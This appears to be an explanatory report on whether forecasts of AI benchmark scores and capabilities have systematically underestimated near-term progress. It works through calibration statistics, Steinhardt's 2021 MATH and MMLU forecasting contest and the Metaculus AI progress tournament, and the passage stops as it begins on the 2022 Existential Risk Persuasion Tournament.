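# Have forecasts of AI capabilities systematically underestimated near-term progress?

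## What it means for forecasts to be biased in one direction

Forecasts of artificial intelligence predict, usually with numbers, what AI systems will be able to do by some date and what will follow from it. Many people who study the risks of AI believe that these forecasts tend to predict less progress than occurs, and to predict it later. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, that "AI capabilities have consistently surprised experts for over a decade". They describe a persistent pattern in which researchers underestimate how soon breakthroughs will come, and they consider this pattern a danger in its own right because safety work planned around slow forecasts will be done too late.

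If forecasts have systematically underestimated near-term progress, anyone who reads a forecast for the next two or three years should shift it towards faster progress. But forecasters may instead be overconfident, so that progress is sometimes faster and sometimes slower than they expect, while the fast surprises get the attention. In that case, shifting the forecast would introduce a new error, and the reader should widen the range in both directions. Even a long list of surprises cannot show which correction is right.

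### Three claims under one name

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie cite contests to predict AI test scores, a survey in which researchers expected AI to be years away from writing a school history essay, sudden jumps in scores on two hard tests in late 2024, and institutions lagging behind the technology. This evidence bears on at least three different claims.

The benchmark claim is that forecasts of benchmark scores have been too low. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. MMLU, for example, consists of exam questions in 57 subjects. Forecasters usually predict the state of the art, which is the highest score that any eligible system will have reached by a given date.

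The impact claim is that forecasts have underestimated AI's effects in the world, such as company revenue, the number of workers who use AI, or damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

The general-AI claim is that forecasts of machines able to do most or all human work have put the date too late.

Any one of these can be true without the others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when it measurably affects society. The gaps between these stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after it was first adopted. A computer scientist who predicts general AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major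 effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate real-world usefulness, though she found the reverse in her own forecasts for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a survey for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how prominent AI would become as a public concern. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, about half of that survey dealt with benchmarks and half with effects in the world, so an average over all its questions would not have tested for bias in either half.

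Some claims are also easier to test than others. Benchmark forecasts are the easiest, because contest organisers can write down in advance how they will decide the outcome (the question's "resolution"). Even so, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) warns that a record can hold many scores and still fail to measure one stable quantity. A system can score well because its training data contained the test questions, as Sarma and colleagues point out, so a surprising score need not mean an equally surprising ability. Revenue is easier to interpret but depends on prices and customers as much as on technology.

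General AI has not arrived yet, so no one can compare forecasts of its arrival date with the actual date. Observers can only see how the forecasts change. When the median date in a survey moves closer, that suggests the earlier forecasts were too late, but the later ones could be wrong instead. The most direct tests therefore use near-term forecasts, meaning forecasts of outcomes due within about three years.

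"Experts were surprised" can refer to superforecasters or to domain experts, and a bias in one group does not prove a bias in the other. Superforecasters are generalists with a strong measured record on short-run questions, often about politics or economics. Domain experts, such as machine-learning researchers, are chosen for their knowledge of the subject and have no particular record as forecasters. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding which kind of expertise deserves more weight on general AI. They add that good performance on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, vague ones.

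### Forecasts as distributions

A point forecast gives a single number, such as "the best score next June will be 50%", and will almost always be wrong by some amount. A probabilistic forecast assigns probabilities to the possible results. The forecaster might give a median of 50%, meaning that a higher score is as likely as a lower one, with a one-in-ten chance of a score below 40% and a one-in-ten chance of a score above 60%. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) argues that forecasts should take this form because forecasting reduces uncertainty but generally does not remove it.

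A forecast in this form already allows for results far from the median. In the example, a score of 63% would be a surprise, but the forecaster gave scores above 60% a one-in-ten chance. Across many such forecasts, about a tenth of the results should land above the 90th percentile, and if none ever did, the ranges would be too wide. Someone who makes forty perfectly judged forecasts on unrelated questions has an 87% chance of seeing at least one result above the 95th percentile, and people will remember that result rather than the others.

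To judge forecasts in bulk, each result needs a place on a common scale. Let F be the forecast's cumulative distribution function, so that F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to results at or below x. When the result x is known, the outcome percentile is

u = F(x).

A result exactly at the forecaster's median gives u = 0.5. If the forecaster gave a 95% chance to a lower result, u = 0.95. Statisticians call u the probability integral transform. To judge bias, high values of u must mean faster progress than expected on every question. When a lower number means faster progress, as with an error rate or the date of a milestone, the analyst therefore uses 1 − F(x).

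If the result is a random draw from the distribution the forecaster stated, it has a 10% chance of falling below the forecast's 10th percentile, a 25% chance of falling below its 25th, and in general a probability p of giving a u below p. Over many questions, the values of u therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. Such forecasts are called calibrated, because their stated probabilities match how often things happen.

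If forecasters habitually expect too little, results land high in their distributions and the values of u pile up near 1 instead of spreading evenly. This is directional bias, a tendency for outcomes to fall on the same side of the forecasts more often than chance allows. If forecasters are overconfident, with ranges that are centred correctly but too narrow, results fall outside the ranges on both sides and the values pile up near 0 and 1. Ranges that are too wide make the values cluster in the middle. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) describes a histogram of the values as flat for calibrated forecasts, roughly triangular for biased ones and U-shaped for overconfident ones.

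By this measure, *The AI Risk Spectrum* counts too many results as underestimates. Its evidence of continuing underestimation includes two results from 2023 that fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of one researcher's forecasts. Both are ordinary outcomes, and the one at the 41st percentile showed slower progress than the researcher's median forecast.

### Ten invented questions

Three hypothetical forecasters each predict the best score a year from now on ten benchmarks. For simplicity, the right forecast for every benchmark is a bell curve centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 8 points. The calibrated forecaster gives exactly this forecast. The low forecaster gives the right standard deviation but centres every curve on 42%. The narrow forecaster centres every curve correctly but gives a standard deviation of 4 points.

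On one of the benchmarks, the best score is 58%. This is one standard deviation above the calibrated forecaster's centre, so u = 0.84. It is two standard deviations above the centre for both the low and the narrow forecaster, so both get u = 0.98 and their mistakes look identical. On another benchmark, the result is 42%. The low forecaster gets u = 0.50 because the result matches the centre of its forecast, while the narrow forecaster gets u = 0.02.

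Say that the ten results, in rising order, are 38, 42, 44, 47, 49, 51, 53, 56, 58 and 62.

| Forecaster | Outcome percentiles, in the same order | Mean | Variance | Below 0.1 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.07, 0.16, 0.23, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.77, 0.84, 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 1 | 1 |
| Low | 0.31, 0.50, 0.60, 0.73, 0.81, 0.87, 0.92, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0 | 4 |
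| Narrow | <0.01, 0.02, 0.07, 0.23, 0.40, 0.60, 0.77, 0.93, 0.98, >0.99 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3 | 3 |

The mean identifies the low forecaster, and the variance identifies the narrow one. A reader who hears only about the three highest results, 56, 58 and 62, can't tell the two apart, because all three are above the 90th percentile for both forecasters. The difference shows up in the low results, three of which fell far below the narrow forecaster's expectations. A collection of cases in which AI beat the forecasts leaves those results out. Real forecasts can be both low and narrow, in which case the values cluster at both ends, but more heavily near 1.

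A best score in AI cannot fall, so a careful forecaster will often put a lump of probability on "no new record". If that lump is 30% and no record comes, the result's position in the forecast distribution, u, could equally be any value between 0 and 0.30. The proper treatment spreads the result evenly over that range, while recording it as 0.30 pushes the values upwards. *The Probability Integral Transform (PIT)*, a tutorial for the scores software package, shows the effect with simulated forecasts that were perfectly calibrated but had such a lump at zero. Always recording the upper value put about 19% of results in the top tenth, which looks like underestimation.

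An even spread also does not prove that forecasts are sound. Gneiting and colleagues rework an example by Hamill in which a forecaster picks at random among three faulty methods, one centred half a standard deviation too high, one half a standard deviation too low, and one 30% too wide. Over 10,000 simulated forecasts, the faults cancel out and the histogram is almost flat. A milder case has occurred with AI forecasts. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found no bias in the pooled questions, although forecasts of benchmarks had been too low and forecasts of computing power and publication counts too high. Pooling can also make sound forecasts look biased, because ten questions that depend on the same new model provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

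### Yes-or-no questions

Many forecasts give only the probability that something will happen by a deadline, so there is no predicted range in which to find the outcome's percentile. The equivalent check is to compare the average probability with the share of events that happened, with every question worded so that "yes" means faster progress. If a forecaster gives ten such events an average probability of 30%, about three should happen. If six do, the errors lean towards underestimating progress.

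Forecasts can be overconfident even when their average probability matches the share of events that happen. *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017) gives the rule meteorologists use, which is that events declared to have probability p should occur a proportion p of the time. Suppose a forecaster gives five events a 10% chance each and five others a 90% chance each, and that two of the unlikely ones and three of the likely ones happen. The average probability was 50% and half the events happened, so there is no sign of directional bias. But the forecaster was far too confident in both directions, because events given a 10% chance happened 40% of the time and events given a 90% chance happened only 60% of the time.

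### Why accuracy scores do not show direction

Forecasting platforms mostly publish scores. The Brier score, used for yes-or-no questions, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect score is 0. The log score is the logarithm of the probability (or, for a numerical question, the probability density) that the forecaster gave to the actual result. Some platforms put a minus sign in front, which makes lower scores better. The log score penalizes misplaced certainty much more than the Brier score does. If a forecaster gives 1% instead of 10% to an event that then happens, the Brier score worsens from 0.81 to 0.98, while the log score, with the minus sign, doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. Both are proper scores, which means that forecasters get their best expected result by stating what they actually believe.

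Neither the Brier score nor the log score shows whether a forecast was too high or too low. Someone who gives 20% to an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.64, and so does someone who gives 80% to an event that does not. On the ten invented questions, the calibrated forecaster's average log score is 3.4, where lower is better. The low forecaster, whose errors all come from expecting too little, scores 3.9. The narrow forecaster, who has no directional bias, also scores 3.9, as would a fourth forecaster who expected too much, centring every curve on 58%.

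## The 2021 forecasts of mathematics and exam scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest to forecast AI test scores for the next four summers. He published the forecasts next to the results, so readers can see the direction and size of each error. Planned Obsolescence, like Grey and Segerie, uses the contest as evidence that people underestimate AI progress.

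### The contest

Steinhardt introduced six forecasting questions in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), a post on his blog, Bounded Regret. Two were about geopolitics, including how the largest AI experiments in China and the United States would compare. The other four were each about the best score on a benchmark on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and a system has to work out each answer rather than pick it from a list. Computer science students who tried the problems scored between 40% and 90%, according to Planned Obsolescence, while the best AI system scored about 7%. MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, is multiple choice, so guessing gives about 25%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44% when the benchmark came out in 2020, and an expert in each subject would score about 90%. Something Something v2 tests whether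 a system recognises what happens in a video. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether a system correctly classifies small images that someone has altered to mislead it.

Hypermind, a forecasting company, ran the contest on its website until the end of September 2021. Entrants gave a probability distribution for each score, and Hypermind combined these into a crowd forecast. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark over the four years, divided according to a proper scoring rule. With 60 to 70 entrants, the prizes averaged about $20 per person for each score. Planned Obsolescence calls the entrants superforecasters, but anyone on the site seems to have been able to enter, so the contest is better evidence about a paid crowd than about superforecasters.

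On MATH, the crowd expected a slow start and then faster gains, with medians of 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. These forecasts looked bold at the time, because the benchmark's creators had reported that larger models did only slightly better than small ones and that substantial progress would probably need new methods. Steinhardt and Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who entered the contest, both expected less than the crowd did and found the 52% hard to believe.

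### The first year

| Benchmark | Crowd forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points | Inside the crowd's 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No, above it |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No, above it |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

Three of the four results were above the forecast, which by itself is weak evidence of systematic underestimation. If each result were equally likely to fall above or below the forecast, at least three of the four would fall above it 31% of the time.

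The size of the misses is better evidence. For both MATH and MMLU, the crowd had given less than a 5% chance to a score as high as the actual one. If the forecasts were calibrated and the four benchmarks were unrelated, two or more such surprises would occur only about 1.4% of the time. But MATH and MMLU are related, because better language models raise scores on both, so the real probability is higher.

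Steinhardt worried that AI abilities were advancing quickly while robustness, which matters for safety, lagged. He may be right, but his evidence is one benchmark, on which the crowd's forecast was off by less than four points.

Gopher, a language model from the AI company DeepMind, scored 60.0% on MMLU in December 2021, already above the crowd's median forecast for the following June. DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, reached 67.5% in March 2022.

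Minerva, a Google language model, set the MATH record in a single jump. Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, attributes the score to several changes that Google made together. Google started with PaLM, a very large general model, and trained it further on technical papers and on web pages with mathematical notation, which earlier collections of training text had often removed. It also prompted the model to write out its reasoning step by step. Finally, it had the model solve each problem many times and took the most common answer, which added almost 17 points. This helps because a problem usually has only one right answer but many possible wrong ones, so correct attempts agree with each other more often than incorrect ones do.

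Forecasters in 2021 had only a few MATH scores to extrapolate from, all from models that did not use these methods. But they could have looked at other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test in which a system predicts the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. This precedent was a reason to give high scores on MATH more than a tiny probability, though it would not have justified a median of 50%.

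### Possible excuses for the misses

Google published the Minerva result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, writes that it raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50%. If Google had published a day later, the official result would have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been a small overestimate. Two of the four results would then have been faster than forecast and two slower. The crowd would still have underestimated progress on MATH, but the error would have appeared in the 2023 question, for which the original median was 21%.

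Another partial excuse for the MMLU forecasts is that Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution could be, which can make forecasters look more certain than they are. Lifland complained about the limit when he entered, and he later thought there was a 40% chance that a wider curve would have put the MMLU result inside his 90% range. The limit is a poor excuse for MATH, where he had not used the full width available. He thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even with a more flexible interface.

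The entrants may also have lacked skill, or had little reason to work hard for $20. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, for a forecast of the best MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety used software that allowed any distribution. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group gave only about a 25% chance to a higher score even in 2026. Because the best score cannot fall, a forecast consistent with this one would have given at most about a 25% chance of reaching Minerva's score by June 2022, and presumably much less.

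Steinhardt suspected that machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the crowd. He had expected less progress than the crowd did, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected even less. One person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But none of these researchers had registered a forecast, so the evidence consists of recollections and conversations. Steinhardt later became more optimistic about experts after some did well when they had to write down probabilities. He suggests that experts put more effort into formal forecasts than into casual remarks, and that those who volunteer to forecast may be better at it than the rest.

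### The second round

After the first results, Steinhardt urged researchers to register forecasts for June 2023, and he registered his own in July 2022. His research group spent an hour on the exercise. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* explains the reasoning, so readers can check it as well as the final numbers.

On MATH, the best score had risen by about 2.9 points a month, and he calculated that another year at that pace would give 85%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large early gain, so he assumed 60% of the previous pace, which gave 71%. He then added up the improvements he could imagine someone making to Minerva, which also gave about 71% if a large company made a serious attempt. He put the chance of no significant progress at about 12%, based on how often companies had published major new models. He listed his own past underestimates among his reasons for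 going higher. His first median was 71%, but he raised it to 73% because the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was at 74%.

For MMLU, he noticed that Minerva was much better than Chinchilla on the science and mathematics subjects. A system with the strengths of both would score about 74%, without any new invention. He then added a year of somewhat slower progress and reached a median forecast of 82%.

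The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt places them at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. Both results are ordinary by that measure, but Grey and Segerie count them as cases of underestimation.

The Metaculus crowd made similar forecasts in July 2022, and Steinhardt judges that it did slightly better than he did. The site's own pages are less useful for checking this because they show later versions of the forecasts. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* gives a median of 76.3% for 2023 and a lower quartile of 70.7%, which is above the actual score. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* gives a median of 86.6%, with half the probability between 85.6% and 87.9%. A range this narrow around the right answer probably dates from after OpenAI published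 GPT-4's score in March 2023, so it is not evidence of foresight.

Hypermind's forecasters had seen the same surprise, but they adjusted enough for only one of the two benchmarks. In July 2022 their median for MATH in 2023 was 64.1%, three times their median of 21% from the year before, and the result fell within their final range. Their median for MMLU was 72.5%, only five points above Chinchilla's score, and the result was again far outside their distribution. A month before entries closed, Steinhardt had publicly pointed out that just combining the abilities of two existing models would beat 72.5%.

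Readers of Steinhardt's review offered possible reasons for the low forecasts. Some entrants may have left old forecasts in place, and Hypermind's display of current scores may have drawn less informed people towards low numbers. One entrant skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Some people would soon know the score that the other forecasters were predicting, but could not reveal it.

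### Whether forecasters learned from the surprise

Steinhardt went from disbelief in 2021 to two good forecasts in 2022, and his reasons for them were mostly right. *Let's Verify Step by Step* achieved the winning MATH score by training GPT-4 further on mathematics. Steinhardt attributes the gain since Minerva mainly to a larger and better-trained model, and to examples that taught it to write solutions in clear steps. He had listed most of these improvements and estimated their sizes about right. He had forgotten that companies also train larger models on more data, and that a new model can be worse in some respects. GPT-4, for example, received much less extra training on mathematics than Minerva.

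Steinhardt correctly thought that researchers could find a better way than a majority vote to choose among many solutions, but this improvement did not count. *Let's Verify Step by Step* gains about 10 more points this way, but it used training data that the contest's rules excluded. With that method, the MATH result would have been roughly 80% instead of 69.6%. By interpolation, 80% is near the 69th percentile of his forecast, so he would have underestimated progress instead of overestimating it.

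Steinhardt cautions that he has only two results, and both relied on GPT-4. If OpenAI had released it after June 2023, both scores would probably have been lower.

Even if the two results were unrelated, they would not rule out a bias. A calibrated forecaster would have a 25% chance of seeing both land in the middle half of the forecast distributions, as Steinhardt did. A forecaster whose distributions had the right width but were centred one standard deviation too low would have an 11% chance. Two such results therefore favour calibration over a bias that large by only a little more than two to one.

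The second round makes it hard to argue that everyone must underestimate benchmark progress. People who studied how Minerva worked and allowed for a slowdown made reasonable forecasts within weeks of a very large surprise. The surprise alone was not enough, since Hypermind's crowd had experienced it too and still underestimated progress on MMLU. Superforecasters and domain experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also underestimated progress on both benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

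### The forecasts for 2024 and 2025

The original contest had two more years to run, but there are no official grades for them. Metaculus wrote its MATH question to resolve in the same way as Hypermind's, but still listed it as awaiting resolution after the scheduled date of August 2025. The comparison below is therefore this report's own.

In 2021 the crowd's median forecast for MATH in June 2025 was 52%, with a range of roughly 40% to 60%. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked Metaculus forecasters for the best score by 1 January 2025, and that question resolved at 94.8%. If the eligibility rules were the same, the best score by June 2025 was at least 94.8%. Barnett's rules may have been stricter, because a commenter on Steinhardt's review noted that they excluded systems with calculators. By 2025 systems had also passed 97% on MATH-500, a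 subset of the problems. The crowd's median was therefore at least about 43 points too low, and the result was far above its range.

For 2024, the original median of 31% was wrong before the year began, because the best score had reached 69.6% in June 2023.

These later misses add little to the evidence from 2022, because Minerva's 50.3% had already exceeded the forecasts for 2023 and 2024 and almost reached the one for 2025. Counting a miss in each of the four years means counting much of the same surprise four times. The 2025 forecast was also made nearly four years ahead, so it is not quite near-term.

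The forecasts made just after Minerva are a better test of what forecasters had learned. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* reports that in July 2022 the Metaculus crowd gave medians of 83% for MATH in 2024 and 88% for 2025. The 2025 result was at least 94.8%, so the median was about seven points too low, compared with 43 for the forecast of a year earlier. Part of this improvement was unavoidable, because a forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low. Seven points is still a large error near the top of the scale, since the crowd expected the best system to get 12% of the problems wrong and the actual share was about 5% or less. Without the crowd's full distribution, nobody can tell how unlikely it considered this result.

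## The Metaculus AI progress tournament

Steinhardt's contest covered only four benchmarks, and much of the surprise came from one of them, MATH. A tournament that Metaculus opened in December 2020 produced a larger and more varied set of forecasts. Prieto's 2023 analysis of those forecasts appears to be the most direct published test of whether AI forecasts err in one direction.

### The questions and the test

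Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned 111 questions. A typical one asked for the best score on an image-recognition benchmark on 14 June 2021. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) describes three main rounds of about 30 questions each and $50,000 in prizes. The rounds covered outcomes roughly 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. Under Metaculus' published rules, entrants had to forecast every question in a round to win a prize for it, so some probably made forecasts on subjects they knew little about.

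By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. All 69 asked for a value on a fixed date or over a fixed period, so the pace of progress did not affect when they resolved. Questions about when something will happen resolve sooner if it happens early, so the resolved ones can overrepresent fast progress.

For each question, Prieto took the Metaculus prediction, a combined forecast that gives more weight to people with better records, as it stood when the question closed. The questions closed between four months and two years before the outcome, so all 69 forecasts are near-term. He then calculated each result's outcome percentile, which is where the result fell in the forecast distribution. He reversed the scale for metrics where lower is better, such as perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text.

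He used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether the percentiles were evenly spread. The test finds the largest gap between the share of results at or below each percentile and the share that an even spread would give. If chance would rarely produce a gap that large, the analyst rejects the idea that the spread is even.

The largest gap among the 69 results was about 13 percentage points. With that many unrelated questions, chance alone would produce a gap of 16 points or more about one time in twenty, so the pooled questions showed no detectable bias.

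### Opposite errors in one pool

Prieto then divided the questions into four categories. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that error. The averages below are derived from his published calculations for every question.

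| Category | Questions | Average outcome percentile | Below 0.1 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 0.63 | 3 | 8 |
| Research papers | 17 | 0.23 | 6 | 0 |
| Computing power | 10 | 0.24 | 3 | 0 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 0.37 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 69 | 0.44 | 14 | 8 |

Errors in opposite directions can cancel when forecasts are pooled. Suppose that four benchmark results fall at 0.56, 0.69, 0.81 and 0.94 in their forecast distributions, and four paper counts fall at 0.06, 0.19, 0.31 and 0.44. The forecasts were too low for every benchmark and too high for every paper count. But the eight values together are evenly spaced and average 0.50, so no test for an even spread would detect either error.

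The tournament average therefore depends on how many questions of each kind the organisers wrote. Without the 17 questions about papers, it would have been 0.51 instead of 0.44.

The difference between benchmarks and the other three categories is larger than chance would easily explain if the questions are unrelated. In a regression, each of the other categories had significantly lower outcome percentiles than benchmarks (p < 0.01). But many of the questions were related, because they were about the same thing at different dates. The 32 benchmark questions covered only 13 measures, and the 17 questions about papers covered six research topics.

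The strength of the evidence for bias on the benchmark questions depends on how closely related the questions are. If all 32 were unrelated and the forecasts were calibrated, an average at least as far from 0.50 as 0.63 would occur only about 1% of the time. If each of the 13 measures counts only once, the average is 0.62 and the probability rises to about 14%. The right probability is probably between these two, because a forecaster can be wrong about a benchmark's score in one year and right about its score in the next.

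### What the overestimates measured

These results may mean that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects in the world lag behind. Prieto mentions this interpretation but doubts that the other questions measured AI progress well. Several were about the TOP500, a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Scientists mostly use these machines for numerical simulations, and some of the fastest had no graphics chips, the usual hardware for training AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on when conferences take place than on how fast a field is growing.

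The individual misses support his doubts. The two worst forecasts of computing power were for graphics performance per dollar. For January 2022, the median forecast was almost three times the actual figure, because supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners had pushed up prices. Alphabet's market value in February 2023 was also far below the forecast, after a year of generally falling share prices.

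A more relevant question was how much computation the largest AI training run would have used by February 2023. The median forecast was 81% too high, but forecasters gave a very wide range, and the result fell well within it, at the 29th percentile.

The tournament provides little evidence for or against the impact claim. It had no questions about how many people use AI or what they pay for it. Most of the forecasts came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they do not cover the period in which AI products became widely used.

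### Why the benchmark forecasts were low

The benchmark misses were much smaller than the one on MATH. Apart from one video-game benchmark, every median benchmark forecast was within 8% of the result. On COCO, which tests how well a system finds and labels objects in photographs, the median forecast for June 2021 was 57.4, with half the probability between 57.3 and 57.6. The result was 58.7, at the 97th percentile of the forecast distribution. Forecasters had been almost sure that the record would stand, but a paper reported a higher score about a month after the question closed.

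Overconfidence alone can produce this pattern. It usually leads to surprises in both directions, but a record score cannot fall, so a forecaster who is too sure that the current record will stand can be surprised only by faster progress.

The bias was also smaller for more distant dates. The average outcome percentile was 0.77 for benchmark results in June 2021, 0.65 for January 2022 and 0.47 for February 2023, the most distant date. This is what one would expect if forecasters were too sure that nothing would change in the next few months. If they had simply underestimated the rate of progress, their errors should have grown with time.

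Another possible reason for the low average in 2023 is that five of the eleven benchmark questions for that date excluded models trained on extra data.

Three benchmark results also have outcome percentiles of 0, partly because each was the lowest value forecasters could choose. Forecasters had put a good deal of probability near that value, and treating each result as falling within that probability, instead of below all of it, would give higher percentiles. The benchmark average of 0.63 is therefore slightly too low. Excluding the three results raises it to 0.69, which is too high, because progress on those benchmarks was slow.

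Prieto saw no common cause behind the biggest surprises, and he did not think they were due to papers published just before the deadline. On the 2022 MATH question, by contrast, a single day made the difference. When discussing the analysis, he said he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks up to then, and that forecasters had probably learned something from the experience.

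### Accuracy and the size of the misses

The forecasts were not very accurate. Metaculus reports log scores without the minus sign, so higher is better, and a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.701, while the average for all resolved numerical questions on the site was 2.17. This means the tournament forecasts typically gave the actual result about 1.6 times as much probability as an even spread would have, compared with about 4.5 times for the whole site. About 30% of the tournament forecasts did worse than an even spread.

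The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tournament because many of its questions closed more than a year before the outcome. This was unusual on Metaculus, and forecasts made shortly before an outcome are generally easier. The tournament's questions may also have been harder, or people may have put less effort into them.

Accuracy did not noticeably decline between forecasts made a few months ahead and those about two years ahead. Prieto estimated the effect of each additional day of lead time on the log score, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.002. Over a year, that interval allows a change of about 0.7 in either direction, which is as large as the tournament's average score, so the data are compatible with a substantial loss of accuracy at longer range.

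Forecasts that were too optimistic often missed by a lot. According to Prieto, when a forecast was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. His figures for the individual questions show a weaker tendency. Of the 38 results below the forecast median, 14 (37%) were below the 10th percentile, compared with the 20% expected from calibrated forecasts. Eight results were above the 90th percentile, close to the expected seven, so overall the excess of large misses came from progress that was slower than forecast.

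### Earlier questions on Metaculus

Two years before Prieto, Dillon (2021) studied 64 resolved AI questions in *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* and found that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. Prieto summarises this result as weak evidence of "bias towards faster progress", which could be misread as meaning that progress was faster than forecast.

This evidence comes mainly from 41 yes-or-no questions, most of which asked whether some development would happen by a certain date. Half closed or resolved within about 77 days, and all did within a year. Forecasters' probabilities implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the probabilities had been right and the questions unrelated, there would have been about a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer happening. Dillon considered the evidence weak because progress on one question often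 goes with progress on others. Some developments also failed to happen because nobody tried, or because a team met the technical standard but did not submit its work to a journal.

The Brier score did not reflect this tilt. Forecasters scored 0.2027, almost exactly the 0.2032 they would have expected if their probabilities had been perfectly calibrated.

Of 16 numerical questions, progress was faster than predicted on eight and slower on eight, which is no evidence of directional bias. But only two results fell within the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight should have been. If the questions were independent, calibrated forecasts would put two or fewer results in that range about 0.2% of the time, so this is strong evidence of overconfidence.

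The remaining seven questions asked when something would happen, and six of the seven events came earlier than forecasters had expected. This count is biased towards showing underestimation because it leaves out events that had not yet happened, so Dillon looked at all 41 questions of this type. Forecasters had given five of the events at least a 75% chance of having happened by then. Only two had, though a third perhaps should have counted. Metaculus also had up to 40 overdue AI questions that their author intended to resolve within weeks but had not resolved 18 months later.

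Prieto reviewed a separate set of 34 questions from late 2019 and early 2020, answered by leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts. They did better than the tournament crowd, with an average log score of 1.766 on numerical questions, and he found no bias. But only 11 of the questions were numerical, so the average outcome percentile would have to be above about 0.67 or below about 0.33 to be distinguishable from chance. A bias as large as the one on the tournament's benchmarks could easily go undetected.

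In May 2023 Metaculus published *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, a review of 152 resolved AI questions, including those from the tournament. On yes-or-no questions, the community forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. On numerical questions, it clearly beat a forecast that spread probability evenly. The review did not test whether forecasts tended to overestimate or underestimate progress, because too few questions had resolved since Dillon's study to show whether his conclusions still held. In the discussion that followed, a Metaculus staff member acknowledged that the community had been overconfident on the numerical questions where it did worst.

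These reviews overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?*, Hobbhahn (2022) judged accuracy and calibration decent on 22 Metaculus questions, but those forecasts date from the tournament's first weeks and cover the same four categories.

Metaculus does not appear to have published a newer record of how well its users forecast AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) collects 11 of the company's analyses from October 2024 to May 2026, but it compares how well AI systems and top human forecasters make forecasts. Sarma and colleagues still say the field needs systematic tracking of forecasters' accuracy on AI questions 6 to 24 months ahead, more than five years after Metaculus opened a tournament with almost the same time ranges.

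## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Entrants to Steinhardt's contest and the Metaculus tournament did not have to prove any skill or knowledge, so their forecasts may have been wrong because they lacked expertise. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly tests this explanation. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, put the same questions to superforecasters and domain experts. The questions covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, so the results also show whether people made the same error about other technologies.

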